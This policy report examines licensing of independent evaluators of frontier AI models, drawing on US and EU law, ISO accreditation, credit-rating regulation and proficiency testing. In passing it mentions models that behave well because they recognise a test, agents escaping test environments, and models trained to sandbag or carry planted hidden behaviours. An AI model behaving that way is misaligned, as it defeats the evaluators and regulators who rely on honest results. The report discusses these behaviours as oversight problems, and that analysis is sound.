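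In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would direct CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models, to license IVOs and set rules on their qualifications, conflicts of interest and methods. CAISI could also suspend or revoke licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The draft would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits and override some state laws.

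The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would likewise require an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, would license IVOs to verify that the largest developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill. *United States*, Tam's overview for companies, notes that Congress has yet to pass any of the bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

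| Scheme | Status in late November 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Must evaluators have approval? | Must developers undergo evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Government Operations Agency | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Government Operations Agency | Yes, from 2029, for audits of compliance with state law | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | Department of Consumer Protection | Only to join the pilot | No |
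| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Nobody | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Attorney General | No | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced | Department of Commerce | Yes, for the required assessments | Yes, twice a year |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI | Yes, for the required audits | Yes, twice a year |

The first compulsory audits in Illinois and the first IVO designations in California could happen at about the same time. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a firm that California had designated, and might do so to show that its auditor was competent, but neither law requires this.

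### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether California should make frontier developers host an IVO inside their laboratories (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. Its outside expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

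They recommend that the state set baseline safety standards for large developers and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. The evaluators (IVOs) would need a licence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

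A licence alone would not relieve the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel this "soft pressure" because they want the laboratories to keep working with them.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised quick action on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which do not include licensing evaluators. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse a particular scheme.

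### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has an approval scheme for evaluators of high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in medical devices, hiring or biometric identification, but it does not cover those who test frontier models. For some of these high-risk systems, the company must have a notified body check the system before sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing firm, that a national authority has approved for this work.

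To win approval, a notified body must show that it is independent of the companies it assesses, has competent staff and sound procedures, protects confidential information and carries liability insurance. The national authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it proved its competence with other documents. The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

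Many high-risk systems never go to a notified body. A company that sells hiring software, for instance, normally assesses its own product. Outside checks are more common for products such as medical devices, where EU law already required them, and for biometric systems whose makers have not followed official technical standards.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but it does not require them to use an approved evaluator. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models, keep information secure,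 and agree to protect commercial secrets.

The developer applies these criteria itself, as in Illinois, and no authority checks evaluators against them in advance. The developer may skip external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. An official list of qualified evaluators would make the second exemption harder to claim.

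The Commission can also evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to do the work, if the information it requested from the developer is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. The experts must have up-to-date knowledge and be independent of AI developers. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. It appoints experts for a particular task, however, so an appointment does little to help others identify competent evaluation firms.

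### Accreditation under international standards

Many industries use accreditation to decide whether a testing firm is competent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the standards but leave accreditation to national bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Each EU country has one such body, while the United States has several competing private ones.

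An accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory, inspection firm or certifier to review its records and watch its staff at work. It grants accreditation for a listed scope of work and returns regularly to check. Accreditation bodies follow a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and assess one another. Four other standards could apply to AI evaluators:

| Standard | Organisations covered | Main requirements | Closest AI work |
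|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Impartiality, competent inspectors and consistent procedures, with room for professional judgement | Reviewing a developer's safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validated methods, estimates of uncertainty, suitable equipment and checks against other laboratories | Testing what a model can do |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A defined set of requirements, and a decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation | Certifying that a model meets a safety standard |
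| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditors who understand AI and have enough time, on top of the general rules for such certifiers | Certifying how a company manages AI risks |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of the four written for AI. It covers firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for policies, responsibilities and risk management. Anthropic was certified under 42001 in January 2025. A 42001 certificate gives some assurance that a company has working procedures for managing AI, but not that any of its models is safe.

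### Does a laboratory standard fit disputed tests?

ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for organisations that run tests, is difficult to apply to AI evaluators because it depends on a laboratory being able to show that its methods work. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its methods by buying and testing a sample with a known amount of lead. It can also send the same sample to other laboratories and compare results. An AI evaluator cannot obtain a model whose tendency to deceive is known with that precision.

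Some AI tests could still meet the standard. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks with a particular harness, it can repeat the test, measure how much the score varies, and let another laboratory try to reproduce it. The score doesn't establish that the model couldn't break into a real bank, because a better harness might raise the score, or the 20 tasks might have little in common with the bank's systems. An accreditation body could reasonably accept the measurement without accepting that conclusion, but readers would have to understand that its approval covered only the measurement.

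Tests of a model's intentions are harder to accredit. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and repeating the test would then produce the same misleading result. Models with planted faults can serve as reference samples, but a tester who finds a planted fault may still miss one that arose during ordinary training.

In forensic science, a laboratory can be accredited before there is good evidence for a method it uses, because it can follow its procedures faithfully whether or not the method works. By 2014 most public crime laboratories in the United States were accredited, and many of them practised firearms examination. In 2016 the president's council of science advisers reported that firearms examination still lacked enough well-designed studies to establish how reliable it was. Many examiners rejected that conclusion.

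Kalkar and colleagues want separate bodies to study whether AI evaluation methods are valid, much as forensic scientists now review the foundations of their own methods. They argue that evaluators should disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, so that a developer can't obtain a pass by withholding information. That rule would matter for a review like Apollo's at OpenAI, where the developer can withhold records on several grounds.

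For now, the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, may suit much of evaluators' work better than the laboratory standard because it allows for professional judgement. An inspector can examine a developer's monitoring system and explain why it seems adequate without claiming to have measured anything. Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 cannot begin until someone writes requirements for models to meet.

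### The case for licensing now

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have made the most developed argument for licensing private evaluators. They believe governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail and move too slowly, while companies that regulate themselves choose their own goals. They propose a "regulatory market", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires every developer to buy oversight from one of the licensees. The private regulators design the rules and tests and compete to find better and cheaper ones. The government checks the outcomes and revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

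In November, California's experts, including Hadfield, recommended a similar scheme in which IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures. Private firms would have a bigger job than rating agencies, which give opinions on borrowers but don't write the rules borrowers must follow.

Competition would improve oversight only if the government could tell good regulators from lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark recognise that developers could capture their regulators and that the government would have to guard against this. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum crash rate and count the crashes. For frontier models, it most wants to avoid a catastrophe, but even a careless regulator might go years without one. A regulator of frontier AI could count smaller incidents, such as agents escaping their test environments, but it would need complete reports from developers,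 which have reason to hide such incidents.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants government to set the goals and independent experts to work out how to verify that they are met. In its own polling, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Support also comes from developers such as Anthropic, which proposed in June 2026 that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and help fund the evaluators. In 2024 it had argued for building a prototype testing regime to learn which standards would work.

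There are practical reasons to set up a formal designation scheme soon. Illinois developers will hire auditors in 2028 even if no one has defined what makes an auditor competent, and OpenAI has already negotiated its own terms with four assessors. The SEC recognised credit rating agencies for 31 years before Congress gave it a formal procedure for doing so, and the three agencies it first recognised still dominate the market.

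### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. In a letter with three technology trade groups, it called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. Laura Bennett, testifying for the Chamber, warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

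The same letter called for auditors to have certified expertise, owe duties of confidentiality and impartiality, and face legal consequences for misconduct. A licensing scheme would include these requirements, so the Chamber's complaint is a better argument for a strict scheme than for having none. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly concluded that audit bills had failed because there was no framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

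The Chamber's warning applies to the law California passed. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the agency can list auditors without testing their methods. Yet every registered auditor must show its registration number on all its advertising for covered audits. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will see the number without ever reading the statement.

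The Chamber also objected that the seven-member commission then proposed in SB 813 could not cover everything from healthcare to cybersecurity, when established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. The enacted law has no commission. It requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing developers. This brings in more expertise but also lets developers help shape the criteria for their own evaluators.

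Keller Scholl's warning about a false sense of safety is harder to answer. If developers can choose the most lenient evaluator, as banks could choose among rating agencies, a licence could make a lenient report more convincing. Revoking the licence, the usual remedy proposed, requires the authority to discover that the report was too lenient, and it will rarely have an event like a bond default to alert it. Licensing is therefore much more useful if developers cannot choose their evaluators.

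Licensing could also narrow an already small field. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share social networks and views about risk with developers' staff. If people from these networks wrote the licensing criteria, evaluators who approached risk differently could find it hard to qualify. Compulsory work may also be too scarce to attract newcomers. For example, if the FRONTIER AI Act covered six developers, it would require only 12 assessments a year across all licensed firms.

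Some critics of state licensing would prefer an industry body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American securities dealers under the SEC's supervision. Rubio-Licht relays a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before release. Such a body could pay experts more than a state agency can, but developers might govern the organisation that tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) instead proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

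### Designation in stages

An authority can start designating evaluators before every test has an agreed standard. Kalkar and colleagues recommend basing designation at first on an evaluator's technical expertise, knowledge of its field and quality controls, which the authority can already verify. As researchers validate methods, the authority would make their use a condition of designation. A small firm could meet the quality requirement with detailed protocols and declarations of interest rather than a compliance department.

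Each designation would cover a defined category of work, as a rating agency's registration does. If no single organisation had all the skills for a job, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. SecureBio could then supply the biological testing for a broader review without qualifying in cybersecurity.

An authority could start designating firms for each type of evaluation as the evidence allowed. It could begin with checks of whether a developer follows its own published framework, which are close to ordinary compliance audits. Capability tests could follow once different evaluators were getting similar results from the same model. Designation for deception tests would have to come last or be provisional, because the validity of these tests is most in doubt.

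Developers and legislators might concentrate on the categories with full approval and neglect the others, even though deception and loss of control are among the most serious risks. A law could prevent this by requiring an assessment of those risks anyway and by making evaluators disclose that they were using unvalidated methods. Developers would then have no approved method to cite as proof of safety, but regulators would at least see what the evaluators had found.

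Designations should also expire, since a firm that was competent in 2027 may be using outdated tests by 2030. The early draft of SB 813 had three-year terms, but the enacted law has none and does not mention categories of work. The law does require the agency to review its criteria regularly, so the agency could try to introduce expiry dates and categories through the criteria it must publish by May 2027.

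## Licensing the individual analyst

American and European regulators approve credit rating agencies and let them choose their own analysts, while Hong Kong also licenses the analysts. None of the American laws on AI evaluators enacted in 2026 has a similar requirement for individuals. California's AB 1405, for example, requires an auditor to assign people who collectively have the necessary skills, but it does not require anyone outside the firm to check them individually.

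### Hong Kong's Type 10 licence

Hong Kong's securities law divides financial business into numbered types, such as dealing in securities (Type 1) and managing assets (Type 9). For each type, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses both the firms and the individuals who do the work. The Hong Kong Financial Secretary's *Securities and Futures Ordinance (Amendment of Schedule 5) Notice 2011* (2011) added credit rating as Type 10 from June of that year, so analysts came under a system designed for the whole financial industry. The law firm Timothy Loh lists the aims as meeting international standards, protecting investors and making Hong Kong's ratings usable abroad. The notice does not attribute bad ratings to incompetent analysts.

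In Hong Kong, an individual needs a licence to prepare credit ratings for the public or subscribers. The SFC's industry FAQ, *Credit rating agencies (CRAs)*, explains that sales staff and assistants who collect financial data without analysing it do not need one. An analyst based abroad can take part in a rating committee by video without a Hong Kong licence.

A licensed representative may prepare ratings, while a responsible officer manages and supervises the work. According to the SFC's *Licensing Handbook* (2020), any director who takes an active part in the business must be a responsible officer, and the SFC keeps a public register of everyone it licenses. Each licence ties its holder to a named firm. Since the SFC does not license sole traders, an analyst can't practise alone.

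Every applicant must be "fit and proper". Under the SFC's *Guidelines on Competence* (2024), a fit person has the technical skill and expertise for the job, and a proper person knows the relevant rules and ethical standards. The statute also lets the SFC consider an applicant's honesty, reputation and finances.

Representatives face modest entry requirements. A graduate in finance, economics, accounting, business or law needs no experience and sits one exam, on Hong Kong's financial regulation. A physics graduate can qualify by adding five hours of training. Applicants without a degree must pass further papers on financial markets and credit rating, or have two years' relevant experience and the extra training. Many analysts can therefore get a licence without taking a test on how to rate a bond. Responsible officers usually need three years of relevant experience in the past six, two years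 as a manager, and a pass in a second paper on regulation. The SFC is sceptical of experience from a firm that did little business, or from a series of short jobs with different employers.

Representatives must then complete ten hours of training a year, and responsible officers twelve, under the SFC's *Guidelines on Continuous Professional Training* (2022). At least five of those hours must concern the license holder's own field, and two must cover ethics or compliance. Ordinary work doesn't count, but publishing a paper does. An analyst who changes jobs keeps the hours already completed that year.

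### Leaving competence to the firm

Credit rating became a regulated activity in Singapore in 2012. A licensed agency vouches for its analysts by notifying the Monetary Authority of Singapore that each named analyst is fit and proper, and the authority enters the analyst on a public register. The authority can refuse or remove people it considers unsuitable.

The United States relies on the agencies even more. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-9, in force since June 2015, each registered agency writes its own standards of training, experience and competence for its analysts. eCFR's *Standards of training, experience, and competence for credit analysts* requires agencies to consider the complexity of the rated securities and whether analysts understand the models they use. An agency must periodically test its analysts on its methods, and at least one person with three years' experience in credit analysis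 must take part in every rating. The American standards also cover analysts at an agency's foreign affiliates, whom Hong Kong would exempt.

When the SEC wrote the rule, it considered having an outside body set common standards, but decided that this would give agencies too little freedom to suit the standards to their size and methods. Congress had separately asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes, whether analysts should have their own professional organisation. GAO's *Credit Rating Analysts* (2015) drew on interviews with all ten registered agencies, about 100 analysts and various outside experts. Many interviewees thought it was too early to create such an organisation because nobody yet knew how well the new rule worked.

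They also doubted that analysts had enough in common to be tested by a single exam. The Treasury had recently asked six agencies to rate the same six hypothetical pools of mortgages, and their ratings differed widely. An exam could cover the basics of financial markets, but GAO found it unclear whether that would improve ratings.

EU law is less specific. Article 7 of the rating regulation requires an agency to ensure that its analysts have appropriate knowledge and experience, but does not require the agency to test them.

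### What a personal licence adds

Licensing lets a regulator check people before they start work. It can also stop someone who has behaved badly at one firm from moving to another. Regulators can sometimes bar people without a licensing system. In 2013, Sean Egan, the founder of the rating agency Egan-Jones, accepted a ban of at least 18 months from rating two classes of securities as part of a registered agency. But without licensing, the regulator has to bring a case before it can exclude anyone, and new employers may have no official record to consult.

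A licence also links a named analyst to the work. This matters less than it might in credit rating, because a committee votes on each grade and several analysts share the responsibility. Timothy Loh reports that when the SFC penalised Moody's over a research report, it fined the firm.

No published study appears to show that licensing analysts has made ratings more accurate. Hong Kong began licensing agencies and analysts on the same day, so it would be hard to separate the two effects, and the big agencies use largely the same methods there as elsewhere. Individual analysts do seem to affect ratings. The economists Cesare Fracassi, Stefan Petry and Geoffrey Tate compared different agencies' ratings of the same companies at the same time. They found in 2016 that some analysts were consistently more optimistic than others, and that bond prices partly reflected this. Requiring analysts to pass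 an exam in securities law would do little to change how optimistic they are.

The evidence about professional records is better. American financial advisers have a public register that lists past misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that advisers with such a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Employers could see these records and often hired the advisers anyway, so a register works best if the regulator is willing to withdraw licences.

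Some people GAO interviewed did not think poorly trained analysts caused the failures of 2008. If pressure from paying clients was the main cause, examinations would have prevented little. A licence could still help analysts resist that pressure, since anyone who signed a dishonest rating would risk their career as well as their job.

### Which AI evaluators would need one

Hong Kong's distinction between preparing a rating and collecting data for it would be hard to apply to AI evaluation. A red-teamer, who attacks a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses, supplies data for the final report. But red-teamers also decide which attacks to try and when to stop, and an unskilled red-teamer may miss a serious flaw. The test designer has even more influence, because a mistake in the scoring can spoil every result. The person who signs the report decides what all the evidence supports.

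Licensing all three would give a regulator the most control, but it would slow the work. Evaluators sometimes bring in a virologist or a professional hacker for a few days, and few such people would take an examination first. AI agents also do part of the analysis, as they did for METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator can't discipline an agent, so a named person would have to answer for how the team checked the agents' work. The exemption for analysts abroad would be a serious gap, since people can run many tests on a model from any country.

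### What an examination could cover

Buyers of AI evaluations currently judge evaluators mainly by reputation. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom's newsletter, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, complains that people's online profiles sound impressive, "but have they ever really done any of this?" According to the article, people with a background in auditing understand evidence and independence, while AI researchers understand how models fail, and few people are strong in both.

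An examination on current methods could be out of date before most candidates had taken it. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and cybersecurity how certification worked there. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) explains that more detailed certifications tend to expire sooner.

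Some of what evaluators need to know will last longer, such as how many trials a claim requires, how to state uncertainty, and why failing to find a dangerous capability does not prove that it is absent. Kalkar and colleagues want experienced evaluators to show that they can design an evaluation, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. An outside body could examine these skills every few years. The firm could test its staff on current methods much more often, as American rating agencies must, and the regulator could inspect those tests.

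Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, with specialisms by sector or region. Holders would have to renew it periodically, and an IVO would keep its designation only if its staff had current certificates. They suggest basing it on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' certificate in AI governance. People earn that certificate by passing a multiple-choice exam, which suits those who check compliance better than those who test models. ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, began offering an AI audit credential in 2025, mainly to people who already held an audit qualification, but neither credential shows that the holder can find a hidden fault in a model.

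Two international standards would help to run a credential, but someone would still have to define what an AI evaluator should know. ISO/IEC 17024 requires organisations that certify people to base their examinations on a study of the job, guard against conflicts of interest between training candidates and certifying them, and recheck competence over time. ISO/IEC 17043 covers organisations that run proficiency tests, in which participants examine the same or similar material and an organiser compares their answers.

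The CDEI found that certification was usually among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because it requires a standard to certify against, but recommended starting the discussion early. In its September 2025 plan for third-party AI assurance, the British science department promised to convene experts to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future profession.

Auditors have tried to organise themselves too. In December 2023 Brown, Rumman Chowdhury and others launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the association planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme. In Fathom's later article, Brown and Chowdhury still described a field with no accepted way to tell who was competent.

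### A blind proficiency test

A practical test would give better evidence of skill than a written one. Suppose an examining body makes 20 copies of one model. It plants a hidden behaviour in ten of them, such as writing insecure code for one customer. It gives the other ten harmless extra training, so that evaluators can't find the faulty copies just by looking for changes. Two teams of evaluators receive the 20 models in random order, with the same access and time, and do not know how many are faulty. They must say which models have a hidden behaviour and describe it.

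| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviours found | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |

Team A found more of the faults, but a team could find them all by flagging every model. False alarms would matter more in practice, where faulty models may be rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 real models had such a fault. At these rates, team A would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag 475 sound models, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. Team B would catch 35 and wrongly flag 95, so about 27% of its warnings would be correct. A regulator might still prefer team A if a missed fault could be catastrophic and someone had time to investigate every warning. A pass mark should therefore cover both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

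Twenty models are too few to rank the teams with confidence. By a standard statistical method, a team that finds seven out of ten faults could have a true detection rate between about 40% and 89%. For nine out of ten, the range is about 60% to 98%, so team B could be better at detection. If a team found 70 of 100 planted faults, the range would narrow to between 60% and 78%. But a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean models would take a team more than three working years at the four days per model that SecureBio had for Astra. An examining body would have to use quicker exercises or combine results from several rounds.

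Real contests suggest that false alarms would be a problem. In 2025, researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to deliberately underperform, and a separate team could not reliably tell them apart from ordinary ones.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and, where feasible, slip unannounced test cases into evaluators' routine work, since people may take more care when they know they are being tested. The public crime laboratory in Houston has mixed mock cases into its workload since 2015. To do this in AI, a developer would have to present a doctored checkpoint as a real one. The developer would then know the answer and could warn an evaluator it favored. A government institute could prepare the checkpoint and tell only one or two people at the company, but in such a small field the secret might still get out.

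Proficiency tests would also mostly measure teams. If a biologist, a programmer and a statistician find a planted fault together, the result is weak evidence that each of them deserves a licence. It would be better evidence for designating their firm.

### Objections to licensing everyone

There may be too few evaluators to license. American rating agencies employed about 4,500 analysts when GAO reported, 88% of them at the big three, and many people doubted that even 4,500 could fund a professional organisation. METR has fewer than 50 people. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, required cryptocurrency exchanges to have experienced people in a new field, then relaxed its requirements when there were too few. Each exchange had needed at least two responsible officers for every licence it held, but only 95 people in the city were approved for the relevant activity, according to CryptoSlate's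 *Hong Kong SFC eases requirements as exchanges face crypto talent crunch*.

Hong Kong's rules do allow for newcomers. The SFC can approve people on condition that they pass the regulatory examination within six months. It can also license a responsible officer whose experience is only indirectly relevant, as long as that officer acts on the advice of a fully qualified one. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to pair an experienced auditor with an AI researcher, and each could learn from the other.

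Kalkar and colleagues worry about evaluators' shared outlook, and the same concern applies to examinations because the examiners would come from the same small circle as the candidates. They could treat that circle's view of AI risk as the correct answer. A candidate who thought evaluators should spend less time on deception and more on failures in hospitals might fail for that reason. The SFC shares control of its list of approved qualifications with a committee that includes academics and industry representatives. An AI committee would need to draw its members more widely, for instance from statisticians, safety engineers and people in the sectors that use the models. Its examination questions should test reasoning about evidence rather than opinions about risk.

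A licence like Hong Kong's would also shut out independent researchers, because the holder must work for a licensed firm. Academics and hobbyists often find ways around a model's safeguards soon after its release, and a law that made them stop would remove one of the few checks that developers do not control. In the United States, it might also conflict with free speech. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that a man could keep publishing an investment newsletter after the SEC had revoked his registration as an investment adviser, because he was not giving readers personal advice. The simplest solution is to require a licence only for reports required by law, and to let anyone test released models and publish what they find.

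### Licensing only the person who signs

A regulator could meet many of these objections by licensing only the signatory. Engineering works this way in the United States, where a licensed professional engineer takes responsibility for plans that unlicensed colleagues helped to draw. The test designers and red-teamers would need no licence, but the signatory would have to show the regulator that these staff were competent and that their work supported the conclusions.

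Financial auditing offers some evidence on whether a signature improves the work. Britain has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name since 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audit quality and fees both rose afterwards. When American regulators made audit firms disclose the partner's name from 2017, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement. Signing may make partners more careful than being named on a form does, or other changes in Britain may explain the difference. Neither rule introduced a new licence, so the studies measure only the effect of naming someone.

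The signatory's examination would be relatively easy to design. Candidates could receive the complete records of an invented evaluation with several planted faults, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data, missing logs, or a claim that rested on five trials. They would have to say which conclusions the records supported. This would test the judgement the job requires, and examiners could write new cases with little effort as methods changed.

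A signature would mean little if the signatory couldn't see the evidence or refuse to sign. The law should give signatories access to every test record the team holds and protect them from dismissal if they refuse to sign. They should also be able to publish a disagreement with the firm. Otherwise the firm could look for someone more willing to sign, or let a junior employee take the blame for the firm's decisions. In a broad review, specialists could sign for the biology or cybersecurity sections while one person answered for the whole.

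Few people would need a licence at first. Six signatories, each taking on two assessments a year, could cover the dozen that the FRONTIER AI Act might require, which largely removes the problem of the small talent pool. But a regulator with only six signatories might hesitate to suspend one, because the next round of assessments could then be late. It would need reserve signatories, perhaps with temporary licences like Hong Kong's, whose holders can skip the industry examination.

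## What happens to judgements when the assessed party pays

A skilled and licensed evaluator may still be lenient with a developer that pays it. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can commission several evaluations and publish only the most favourable. Economists who study credit ratings treat this shopping as a separate problem from leniency, because a rule that stops one may not stop the other.

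### Leniency to keep a client

An assessor that finds a serious fault must weigh the cost of reporting it against the cost of playing it down. In an invented example, a client is worth $10 million in future fees, and an adverse report has a 30% chance of losing that client, so an honest report costs the assessor $3 million on average. A lenient report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure costs $60 million in fines, damages and lost business. The lenient report therefore costs $1.2 million on average, which is less than the honest one.

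| | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Probability of exposure rises to 5% | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost of exposure rises to $150 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Assessor has only $20 million to lose | $3 million | $0.4 million |

Leniency is profitable until the probability of exposure reaches 5% or the cost of exposure reaches $150 million. A small firm is harder to deter because it can't lose more than it has. If it has only $20 million to lose, the probability of exposure has to reach 15% before honesty becomes cheaper. Most AI evaluators are small, so raising the chance of catching them might deter leniency more than threatening a huge fine. Slow detection weakens the deterrent further, since the manager who approved a lenient report may have left by the time anyone discovers it.

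Accountants whose failings are exposed face very different consequences. Scholl notes that accountants to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000, while Arthur Andersen's clients deserted it after Enron collapsed.

Experts can favour whoever hired them without realising it, so leniency need not come from deliberate calculation. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in 2013 with about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. All scored the same offenders' files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was wider on the test that left more to their judgement. An AI evaluator has similar room for judgement when deciding how hard to search for deception or whether to accept the developer's explanation of a strange result.

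### Shopping among honest assessors

Shopping for assessors, where a developer commissions several assessments and publishes only the best, inflates published scores even if no assessor is lenient. Suppose that assessors' scores for a model's safety are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Publishing the better of two scores would then overstate the model's true score by about 5.6 points on average, and publishing the best of three would overstate it by about 8.5 points.

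The effect is easier to see with a pass mark. The last column of the table below shows the chance that a model whose true score is 10 points below the pass mark gets at least one pass.

| Assessments commissioned | Average excess in the best score | Chance that an inadequate model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 29% |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 40% |

When a developer commissions three assessments and readers see only one report, they are misled because they assume there was only one assessment. Readers who knew about all three could allow for the selection. Requiring the developer to disclose every assessment it commissioned would therefore help, but punishing dishonest assessors would not.

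The gain from shopping also depends on how much assessors disagree. If three quarters of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, such as the same flawed set of test questions, the best of two scores would exceed the true score by only 2.8 points. In a 2009 model, the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assumed that rating agencies were honest and that investors didn't fully allow for the ratings they never saw. In the model, agencies give a simple bond similar ratings, so the issuer gains little by asking several. They disagree more about a complex security, so the issuer can gain a lot by choosing which rating to publish, and this choice biases the published ratings even though each agency's own ratings are unbiased.

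Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled leniency and shopping together in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an agency privately learns whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating, which the issuer buys only if it is favourable. Some investors trust any rating they see, and the more of them there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer. The agency inflates its ratings once the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. A second agency can make matters worse, because the issuer can then take the better of two ratings.

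An issuer can shop for a favourable rating only if it can suppress the ratings it dislikes. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this is difficult with ordinary American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all of them whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies have much less public information about structured securities, so an issuer can avoid a rating by withholding the details.

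Banks can shop for ratings of structured securities and leave little record of it. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) describe how banks sought ratings for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in layers. The banks had free use of the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

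### Evidence from credit ratings

S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P's switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which cut an issuer's borrowing cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

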